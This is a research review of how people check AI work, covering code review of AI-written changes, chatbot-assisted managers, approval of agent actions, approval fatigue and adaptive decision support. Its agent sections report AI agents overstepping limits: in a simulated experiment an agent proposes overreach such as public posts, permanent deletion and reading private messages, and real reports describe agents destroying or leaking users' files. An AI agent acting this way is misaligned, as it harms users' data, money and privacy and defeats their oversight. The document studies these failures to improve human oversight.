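Software teams have a formal checking step in which a colleague usually reviews a developer's pull request, a set of proposed code changes, before the team merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

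Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Other changes at the company may have contributed, and the researchers' preferred estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

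| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests before the change, the company later had about 310. Reviewers commented on 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

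The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment doubled. A reviewer may approve without comment after reading the code carefully and finding nothing wrong, or because they had no time for a careful review.

Reviewers seem to have checked AI-written code rather than simply approving it. When He, Agarwal and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

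### What merge and revert rates can show

The company's quality figures changed little. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

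A stable merge rate is weak evidence of how well people checked, because a lenient reviewer will approve good and bad code alike. The revert rate depends less on the reviewer, but it captures a fault only if someone notices it and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Code that works today but will be hard to maintain affects neither rate. Bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests as a whole (2.6 times against 1.8), and the company's data could not show whether the fixes were to old code or new AI-written code.

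Even if the company counted every fault that got through, it would not know how many the reviewers had caught. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch half, so 25 get through. If better AI tools halve the number of faulty changes to 25 and reviewers stop catching any, 25 still get through. To measure how many faults reviewers catch, the company would also need to know how many changes were faulty before review.

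Studies of other software projects give a mixed picture of how often people review AI-written code:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no traceable AI use, and typically 8.1 points fewer of those with it. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell.
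- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.
- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing unreviewed. Among projects that did, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, but that those from four of five agents drew more comments.

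Some of the disagreement comes from the method of counting. A few large projects can dominate a total across all pull requests, so *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* calculated a rate for each project first. Its figures also suggest that teams skip review mainly where they expect a mistake to do little damage, which is a sensible use of limited time if they judge the risk correctly. The extra comments are harder to interpret because they could come from closer attention or from code with more problems.

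### Factory managers with a chatbot or a dashboard

Professionals also use AI to find information, and must then decide how far to trust what it reports. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries to solve three problems with simulated factory data. Some questioned a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and the others searched the same data on a dashboard of charts and indicators.

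| Problem | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Seconds with chatbot | Seconds with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 | 118 |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 | 181 |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 | 339 |

Managers who used the chatbot were faster on the easiest problem, finding the day with the lowest consumption. On the other two problems, neither accuracy nor time differed clearly between the groups. Managers who used the chatbot reported lower cognitive load on all three problems, but the difference on the hardest was less than half as large as on the easiest.

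Figliè and colleagues suggest that harder problems required managers to compare several figures, which stay in view on a dashboard but are spread over a conversation with a chatbot. The problems always came in the same order, so practice with the dashboard may also have narrowed the gap. The chatbot made the hardest problem feel easier, but managers still got only about half of the available marks, so a low workload score is a poor sign that people have checked enough.

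Managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could first verify its output with another analytical tool, but verifying would use up some of the time the chatbot saved. The experiment did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors managers caught.

### How many people say they verify?

Outside formal review, most evidence about checking is self-reported. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 84.6% said they cross-checked AI answers with an outside source. Google was the most common choice (64.5%), followed by academic or other authoritative databases (24.1%) and Wikipedia (13.9%). The median number of sources was one, but the survey seems to have counted kinds of source, so a person who opened five pages through Google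 would count as using one.

The 84.6% is the share of users who say they cross-check, not the share of answers they verify. A person who checks one answer a month could truthfully say that she cross-checks. People may also overstate a habit that sounds responsible. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which recorded clicks, most people never opened a source. The two results are compatible if most people check sometimes but leave most answers unchecked.

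The respondents were also unusual. They answered through social media and professional networks, 95% were under 35, and most had a university or college education.

Users who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to say they verified answers (91.5% against 80.8%). Those who complained of slow or weak internet connections were somewhat less likely to (80.7% against 87.2%), though this difference could be due to chance. Oyemike and colleagues point out that checking an answer online requires the good connection these users lack. So the effort of verifying the same answer in the same interface depends partly on where the user is.

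### What workplaces add to the laboratory evidence

Workplace records show how people check when they have to fit it around other work for months. In the maze experiments, people accepted more wrong answers when checking took more effort. The software company's reviewers faced a similar choice about how much to check when their load doubled, and they left a larger share of the code without comment. The heavier load may also have tired them, but the records don't show whether they commented less because of fatigue or because they chose to look only at risky changes.

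At work, several people and programs may also share responsibility for a check. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of faults alone, and her company adds a program that catches 40%. If she keeps checking as well as before, she catches half of the remaining 60%, and together they catch 70%. If she relaxes and catches only a tenth of what the program misses, together they catch 46%, fewer than she caught alone. Experiments in which one person decides each case can't reveal this effect. The software study can't measure it either, because nobody knows how many faults there were.

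Workplace studies also rarely assign people to workflows at random. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and those who started early were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues. To account for this, He, Agarwal and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, but a developer who changed other habits in the same month could still distort the estimate. The chatbot trial with real patients avoided this problem by randomizing patients, though it still had no list of the chatbot's errors.

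Both kinds of evidence indicate that even trained people check selectively. The studies measured different behaviour, which could explain why they seem to conflict on whether people defer to AI. Radiologists followed many wrong suggestions in experiments, while specialists' notes showed no sign of copying and reviewers wrote more comments on AI-written code. But a reviewer can question the style of an AI-written change at length and still miss the fault in it. An employer could test for this by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of approved work without seeing the first reviewer's decision. This would give a rough count of the errors that got through, excluding any that both reviewers missed.

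## How much should people review when an AI agent takes many actions?

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a mailbox, buying a ticket or deleting a file, and it can do damage before there is a finished result to review. Its user can check the plan, approve each action, approve only the consequential actions or inspect the result. Approving every action gives the user the most chances to stop a mistake, but users of coding agents say they stop reading the requests when there are too many.

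### What a person can see at each point

In an experiment in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an agent takes 18 actions over a day to get its user to an early flight. These include finding the booking in her email, adding the trip to her calendar, booking a $35 ride to the airport and messaging her roommate. Each request for approval works like advice, so she can overrely by approving a harmful action or underrely by refusing a useful one.

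| What she reviews | Judgments | Errors she can see | Errors she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 1, covering every planned step | A misunderstood goal, a missing or unnecessary step | A wrong date or recipient that the agent chooses later |
| Each action | 18 | A wrong recipient, amount or file | Harm from several actions that each look harmless |
| Actions that spend, send, delete or read private data | 13 | The same errors, in those 13 actions | Errors in the other five, such as a wrong time in the calendar |
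| The result | 1, covering everything that happened | A wrong or incomplete outcome | Side effects that the result doesn't show |

An early error can also make later requests look right. If the agent misreads the flight time, a request to book a ride for the matching hour will seem sensible to a user who has forgotten when the flight leaves. If the user finds the error only at the end, the agent may have to redo most of the day's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

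Reviewing the result can also come too late. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that made the timing clear. But in 40% of the cases where recoverability was known, the user could not fully recover what the agent had destroyed or leaked. People are more likely to report dramatic losses, so these figures don't show how often ordinary use goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people need to oversee agents while they run, because no one can reliably catch their errors from the output alone.

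### Reviewing the plan and helping to carry it out

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined how users' involvement in planning and execution affected their trust in an AI agent and the outcome of its work. The study had 248 participants and covered six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. In a simulated environment, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out one action at a time.

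User involvement helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, which improved the agent's performance. The agent worked well when the plan was good and the user stepped in where necessary during execution. But involvement did not help people match their trust to whether the agent was right. The researchers think plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also imposed a high cognitive load and made people less confident in their decisions.

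In some tasks, users made the plan worse. This risk grows as agents improve, as does the risk of users rejecting correct advice. The agents in *Plan-Then-Execute* date from early 2025 or before, so how often users improve plans rather than damage them may well be different now. *Plan-Then-Execute* recommends tailoring involvement to the task and the user instead of asking for the same amount every time.

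An agent may also depart from a good plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The questions about a plan's assumptions described earlier might reveal weaknesses in the plan, but they can't show whether the agent will follow it.

### Setting rules in advance

Yan tested whether people could avoid repeated requests by deciding once. In August 2026, 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised the simulated day described above. Eleven of the agent's 18 proposed actions were necessary for the task. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for: calling the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly about the trip, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading her bank transactions, and reading her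 private messages.

Each participant used one of three designs:

- Per-action approval: the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Automated review: a language model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant.
- Standing rules: before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

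| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Standing rules cut requests by about 40% compared with per-action approval, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach after adjustment (95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted time saving of 13 seconds could be due to chance. The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automated review did not remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs.

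### Why people approved what they could have ruled out

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Under these rules, they were asked to approve 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically, and "never" rules blocked 31.

If participants had approved each of these requests as often as people with per-action approval did, the standing rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, almost exactly as much as per-action approval. So protection was lost because people approved overreaching requests, not because their rules let overreach through automatically.

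The experiment doesn't show why the standing-rules group approved more, because the designs differed in when people made decisions, how many requests they saw and which actions those requests covered. A participant who had told the agent to check with her may have seen each request as a sign that her rule was working, but Yan did not collect people's reasons. Some of the standing-rules group joined later without random assignment, but this is unlikely to explain the result, since the gap with per-action approval was 25.0 points among the 94 participants from the original randomised sample.

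People also sometimes welcome overreach. All 31 people whose rules required the agent to ask before making the airport call approved it, as did 88% of those asked to approve every action. A traveller who hadn't thought of insurance may be glad to be offered it. When Yan compared the outcomes with preferences that participants had stated before the task, standing rules were not significantly worse than automated review at matching those preferences.

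Other approvals are harder to defend. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take that kind of action, had then set an "ask" rule, and later received a request for it. Participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and they had no real money or private data at stake.

Broad categories made it hard for participants to decide in advance. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the airport ride, while an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Narrower rules based on the amount, recipient or purpose could settle more cases but would take longer to set up. The breadth of the categories does not explain every "ask" rule. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for private data, though both actions in that category were overreach and blocking them would not have affected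 the task. Participants could not have known this when they set the rule.

Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, even though standing rules blocked the least overreach.

### Approval fatigue

A coding agent can run hundreds of commands and file operations in one session, and its users may start approving requests without paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

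Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

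Users relaxed less about some requests than others. In the survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. These are self-reports, but they suggest that users already try to save their attention for consequential actions, even when the agent asks about everything.

Some users were harmed because they had stopped checking. Zhong and colleagues judged that problems with user review had contributed to the misuse in 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions to run without individual approval, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request had given users too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems.

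In 2026, two agent developers, Anthropic and Perplexity, also described approval fatigue as a weakness of human oversight in their responses to a US government consultation on agent security. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. They also note that Anthropic introduced an automated mode partly to reduce approval fatigue.

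The 93% approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 950 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve those 950, or 95% of the total. Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may be monitoring the agent instead of approving each action.

### Saying what an action will do

A request can also be hard to judge because it shows a technical command instead of what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user sees a long line of code that tests for a file, edits it and searches it, although its only effect is to replace one word. A short command can be just as hard to judge if it starts a script whose contents the user can't see.

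Even a plainly worded approval request can hide the harm if it describes only the next action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, imagine a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the user can recognise the problem only if she knows where the contents came from.

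The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The simplest gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones to state the action's consequence, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

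| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from providing more information, not from organising it. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence statement than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People with the statement decided about five seconds faster than people with the log and reported a similar cognitive load. People found both the statement and the log much more demanding than the short description.

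When harmful requests are rare, the extra information leads people to refuse many more legitimate actions than unsafe ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in this experiment. Replacing the short description with the consequence statement would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. That might be worthwhile for payments or permanent deletions, but hardly for calendar entries. The benefit could be even smaller in practice, because people who see only one harmful request in 100 may stop looking for them.

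The consequence statement also didn't help in some of the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests whether they saw the statement or the log. All the statements were correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a statement leaves out a consequence and makes a harmful action look harmless.

Plain language alone is not enough. Yan's participants saw descriptions such as "Read your private messages", and 74% of those the agent asked under standing rules still said yes. The better screens in Hossain and colleagues' experiment also repeated the user's original instruction beside the action. This may have helped people notice when the two conflicted, but the experiment did not test that feature separately.

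### Actions that the user can undo

Moving an email to the trash and permanently deleting it are both deletions, but only the second is hard to reverse. Salerno and colleagues recommend that an approval request show users whether and how they can undo the action, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation when they can't. The recommendation is based on interviews, including one with a participant who was wary of deletion requests and relied on backups to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues did not test whether this information would change what people approve, and neither did Yan or Hossain and colleagues.

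An agent may not need to ask before taking an action that the user can undo. Yan proposes, but did not test, a design that gives the user a short countdown to cancel the action and a chance to reverse it afterward. The user would still have to be watching during the countdown or notice the mistake later.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can edit and delete files without asking each time, and the user reviews the combined changes at the end. YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.

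On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as usual (99%) and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents found and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agents left them for the user to accept or reject. The user would then have to recognise the harm in a list of changes that the agent had found reasonable, and a long list could tire the user just as repeated requests do.

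## How can a workflow be matched to the task and the user?

Users who have a long list of an agent's changes, or more AI advice than they have time to check, must decide which items to examine closely. After their fact-checking experiment, He and colleagues concluded that no single workflow suits every case and called for systems that switch between several. Which design suits a case depends largely on five conditions.

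### Five conditions

| Condition | Design it favours | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is rarely wrong and its errors do little harm | Advice alone, with a review of a sample | Moderate |
| One kind of error does far more harm than the other | A thorough check of the answers that could cause it | Weak, mostly arithmetic |
| The user can test the answer faster than she could find it | Short evidence or clearly linked steps beside the advice | Strong for tasks with definite answers |
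| The user knows something important that the AI doesn't | Her own answer first, then advice without persuasive reasons | Weak |
| There are many cases and little time | Immediate advice on most cases and slow checks on a few | Moderate for speed, weak for how to choose the few |

Checking an AI's advice helps only if people are good enough at telling right advice from wrong, and the more accurate the AI, the better they must be. In two experiments, fact-checkers who judged sub-facts and car buyers who saw separate valuations were not good enough, even though the AI systems were right only 70% to 75% of the time. Neither experiment tested an AI that is rarely wrong.

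Most experiments counted both kinds of error equally, so the case for matching checks to the harm an error could cause rests on calculations like the one about missed tumours. The rates in these calculations may also change in practice, because a radiologist who fears missing a tumour may reject more negative results, both correct and incorrect. And as Holstein and colleagues argue, the people who do the checking need a reason to make the effort.

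The best-supported condition for a good match is that the user can test the answer. People caught more errors when a route was drawn on a maze or when a graph linked the quantities in a calculation. The benefit depends on evidence that settles the question, and the fact-checkers' documents sometimes didn't settle it. A designer can check this in advance by asking a few users to settle old cases from the evidence alone.

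The evidence on users who have information the AI lacks is mixed. In the hiring experiment, such users deferred to the AI more when they saw its reasoning, but only by about four percentage points. Radiologists did better with a language model's reasoning than with its diagnosis alone. They could check the medical reasons against the scan, but the hiring AI's reasons did not show how much the missing fact mattered. Telling users which facts the AI lacks and how much they matter might work better than either showing or leaving out its reasoning, but neither experiment tested this.

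### What makes a task complex?

Designers often want to give people more support on complex tasks, but tasks can be complex in different ways. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) uses Robert Wood's framework to distinguish three kinds of complexity, none of which depends on the user's ability. Component complexity is the number of distinct pieces of information a task requires, coordinative complexity is the number of steps, and dynamic complexity is how much either changes over time.

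By this account, a claim with nine documents has high component complexity, so it seems reasonable to shorten and organise the evidence. A long calculation has high coordinative complexity, so the system could show how the steps depend on each other. An agent's travel booking becomes dynamically complex if the airline keeps changing the flight, so the agent could ask the traveller for approval just before it pays. Salimzadeh and colleagues reviewed 127 studies of AI-assisted decisions and found that few had considered complexity. They did not test whether support should be matched to complexity in this way.

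Complex tasks can increase people's need for the AI while making its errors harder to spot. Earlier results conflict on which effect matters more. According to Salimzadeh and colleagues, two studies found that people did worse or missed more errors when they had more features to consider. Another found no effect on performance, because participants improved with practice. Most tasks in the review required a small or moderate number of pieces of information, while the highly complex ones tended to carry more risk and require expertise. Results from simple tasks may therefore transfer poorly to the work designers most want guidance on.

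### Working against a timer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 people to spend 20 minutes treating imaginary aliens (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*). Treating each alien meant solving a logic puzzle, using symptoms and rules to choose a medicine. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%. Participants earned a full mark for the best medicine and half a mark for the weaker one.

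Some people worked with an on-screen timer and others worked without one. In the table, overreliance is the share of wrong or weaker recommendations that people followed.

| | No AI | Advice shown first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without timers | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Seconds per puzzle without timers | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Overreliance without timers | n/a | 41% | 36% |
| Accuracy with timers | 51% | 74% | 76% |
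| Seconds per puzzle with timers | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Overreliance with timers | n/a | 59% | 44% |

Without timers, results did not differ significantly on any measure between people who saw the AI's advice first and people who answered before seeing it. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster and about as accurate, but they followed more bad advice. At those speeds, they would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn 22 marks, while people who answered first would finish 22 and earn 17. An organisation with a long queue might prefer the faster workflow, while one that can delay some cases and is seriously harmed by each wrong recommendation it follows might prefer the slower one.

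Time pressure may also create lasting habits. In a separate experiment with 159 people, those who had worked against timers kept working at a similar speed after the timers were removed.

### Two hundred claims and 300 minutes

Suppose a fact-checking desk receives 200 claims a day, each with an AI verdict of "true" or "false", and has 300 minutes of reviewers' time. A quick check takes one minute. A step check, in which a reviewer tests each part of the claim against documents, takes four. Step-checking every claim would take 800 minutes, but quick-checking them all would take 200 and leave time to step-check 25.

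Suppose also that the AI is wrong about 20 claims and that quick checks catch four, leaving 16 errors. Assume, generously, that a step check is always right. The desk could step-check the 25 claims on which the AI was least confident, which in this example contain eight of the remaining errors.

It could instead choose the 25 claims for which a wrong verdict would do the most harm, such as medical ones. Suppose an error in one of these claims does 10 units of harm, an error in any other claim does 1, and the AI's confidence is unrelated to the stakes. If errors are equally common in both groups, two of the 16 errors are in high-stakes claims, and the total harm is 2 × 10 + 14 × 1 = 34.

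| How the desk chooses 25 claims | Errors found, of 16 | Harm avoided, of 34 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest AI confidence | 8 | 17 | Errors the AI makes confidently, including one in a high-stakes claim |
| Highest stakes | 2 | 20 | All 14 errors in ordinary claims |
| At random | 2 | 4 | Seven-eighths of the errors, on average |

Choosing by confidence finds four times as many errors, but choosing by stakes prevents slightly more harm. If a high-stakes error does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary one, choosing by stakes prevents 2*k* units of harm and choosing by confidence prevents *k* + 7. The desk should therefore choose by stakes when *k* is greater than 7.

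Ranking claims by the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause would be better still. If an error in a medical claim has a harm score of 10 and an error in an ordinary claim has a score of 1, a medical claim with a 5% chance of being wrong has an expected harm of 0.5. It should come before an ordinary claim with a 30% chance of being wrong, which has an expected harm of 0.3. This works only if the AI's confidence scores are reliable.

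Checking a random sample finds few errors, but it lets the desk test those scores and estimate how many errors get through. If the desk reserved five of its 25 daily step checks for random claims, it would have 100 results after 20 working days. Eight errors among them would suggest that roughly 4% to 15% of the verdicts are still wrong after a quick check.

The desk should also question the quick checks. They take 200 minutes and catch four errors, whereas 50 step checks on random claims would catch five in the same time. A quick check that takes a quarter as long as a step check has to catch more than a quarter as many errors to be the better use of time. The quick checks also lower accuracy if reviewers wrongly reject more than four of the 180 correct verdicts. They may still be worth keeping if they help reviewers spot doubtful claims for a step check.

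### Systems that choose how to help

The desk in this example follows a fixed rule, but a system can also learn from data what to show. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a task in which people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The system could show its advice with a reason, only the reason, a button that revealed both, or nothing.

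The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people who received the four kinds of help largely at random. They sorted the decisions into 64 situations, based on the factor that decided the case, whether the AI was right, the person's need for cognition and two measures of the person's knowledge. They then scored each kind of help with

reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

Here p is 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, d is the same for a later answer given without AI help, and λ sets how much learning counts. With λ at zero and future decisions ignored, the method amounts to choosing, for each situation, the kind of help after which people were most often right. The data for this were thin, since the 142 people made 3,408 decisions, or about 13 for each combination of situation and help.

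The researchers then tried the learned policies on new groups of 316 and 964 people. Both times, people whose help was chosen to improve accuracy did better than people who always saw the advice with a reason. Some also did better than the AI alone. In the larger experiment, people with a lower need for cognition were 77% accurate with this policy, compared with 73% for the AI.

Most of this success probably came from giving the policy information that a real system would not have, namely whether the AI's advice was wrong. The policy usually withheld wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. With only two sets of exercises to choose from, a system with this information could have recommended the other set whenever its advice was wrong and been right every time. The experiments show that withholding bad advice helps, but not that a system can detect bad advice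 well enough to withhold it.

Adapting help to the case also seems to have mattered more than adapting it to the person. The best help for accuracy did not differ significantly between people with higher and lower need for cognition. The best help for learning did differ, but the policy designed for learning led to better results on later questions than the accuracy policy only in the smaller experiment, and only among people with a lower need for cognition.

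### Adapting to people who overrely

A person's behaviour may be a better guide to choosing a workflow than a personality questionnaire. In a timed experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who followed bad advice early on tended to keep doing so. On hard puzzles, the half who overrelied more were right 70% of the time when they answered before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw it first. The other half were about equally accurate either way, and faster with the advice first. The researchers found this pattern through exploratory analysis, so it needed a separate test.

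*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) describes a quick way to identify people who overrely on AI. The researchers deliberately gave wrong advice on some easy puzzles and recorded who followed it. After two of these probes, which took about six minutes, they could tell with 92% accuracy whether a person was in the half that overrelied more. Those people then saw advice before answering when the AI was right and no advice when it was wrong. The others answered before seeing the advice on easy puzzles where it was not wrong, and saw the advice before answering on all the rest.

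In the initial experiment with 147 people, overreliers given this personalised policy scored 4 points above the AI's accuracy, while overreliers who always saw advice first scored 3 points below it. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). In the follow-up experiment, the policy improved overreliers' accuracy, while the other half of participants did about equally well under every policy. These policies also used the answer key to decide when the AI was uncertain.

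Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted the AI's behavior to changes in the user's trust instead. Their AI gave supporting reasons when trust was low and reasons against its own advice when trust was high, which improved accuracy by up to 20%. Making people wait before answering when their trust was high also reduced overreliance. This approach does not require knowing whether the AI's advice is right. But if a user trusts the AI most when it is right, seeing reasons against the advice could lead her to reject a correct answer.

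*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested support for people on 122 questions for which an AI had low confidence. The AI answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly, so low confidence identified a group of questions that needed attention. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where its first choice was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

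The paper interprets this gap as overreliance, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people did no worse than they had unaided. In the alternative workflow, people answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. This carried less risk of overreliance, but where the AI was right, people scored 25.1 points lower than with the two answers, which works out to about 8 points below their unaided accuracy. A designer can use low confidence scores to find where people need help, but not to determine what kind of help will work.

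### Explanations in layers

A designer can also let users choose how much they see. The screen might begin with the verdict and one line of support, and put the documents and full reasoning behind clicks. This saves reading time, but the hidden material helps only people who open it. When Buçinca and colleagues put the advice and its reason behind a button, people with a lower need for cognition clicked it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people with a higher need. Similarly, most people who were given source links never opened one.

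The top layer should therefore contain whatever is most likely to expose a mistake. For the GATS claim, that would be the treaty sentence that binds all WTO members, with a note that it covers the GATS. The rest of the treaty can go in the layer below. A warning that two sources conflict also belongs at the top, since a user who sees no sign of a problem has little reason to open the lower layer.

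Starting a layered explanation with the AI's reason but not its answer is riskier. In the larger exercise experiment, people with a lower need for cognition learned more when they saw only the AI's reasons than when they also saw its advice, but they were misled more often when the AI was wrong. They may have thought about the reasons and found them convincing. None of these experiments compared a layered explanation with the same material shown all at once.

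### What adaptive systems can get wrong

A system that adapts to people will misjudge some of them. At 92% accuracy, it would put eight of every 100 users in the wrong group. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliers as the half who overrelied more, so half of any team would be labelled overreliers, even if all its members were excellent checkers.

People's habits can also change with the conditions. In the experiment that switched the timers on and off, people's overreliance during an unhurried first period did not predict how much they overrelied afterwards. An employer might therefore have to keep testing people by giving them wrong advice, which would be dangerous on live cases. A hospital could use old cases with known outcomes, but doctors might recognise them as tests.

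An interface that keeps changing may be harder to use well. Without timers, people who saw advice first on only some puzzles followed more of the bad advice than people who saw it first on every puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, and did not find it under time pressure. A user who works out that the system withholds advice when it is unsure may also stop checking the advice it does show.

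Unreliable confidence scores could remove most of the benefit of withholding uncertain answers. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. If the system withheld only the ten wrong answers and the user accepted the rest, the user would get 96 cases right. With more realistic scores, the system might withhold seven of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. The user would then decide 16 cases alone, getting about ten right, and accept 84 answers, of which 81 are right. The total would be just under 91, barely more than the 90 they would get by accepting every answer.

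*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) describes a system that learns when to offer each person a language model's help. Such a system could learn that one user benefits from help that another doesn't need, but only where someone finds out whether past decisions were right.

### What the law asks for

US federal law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. To meet this condition, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a plain-language description of how the software works, the data it is based on and how well it performed in testing, in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because clinicians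 may not have time to review the basis of its recommendations. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images.

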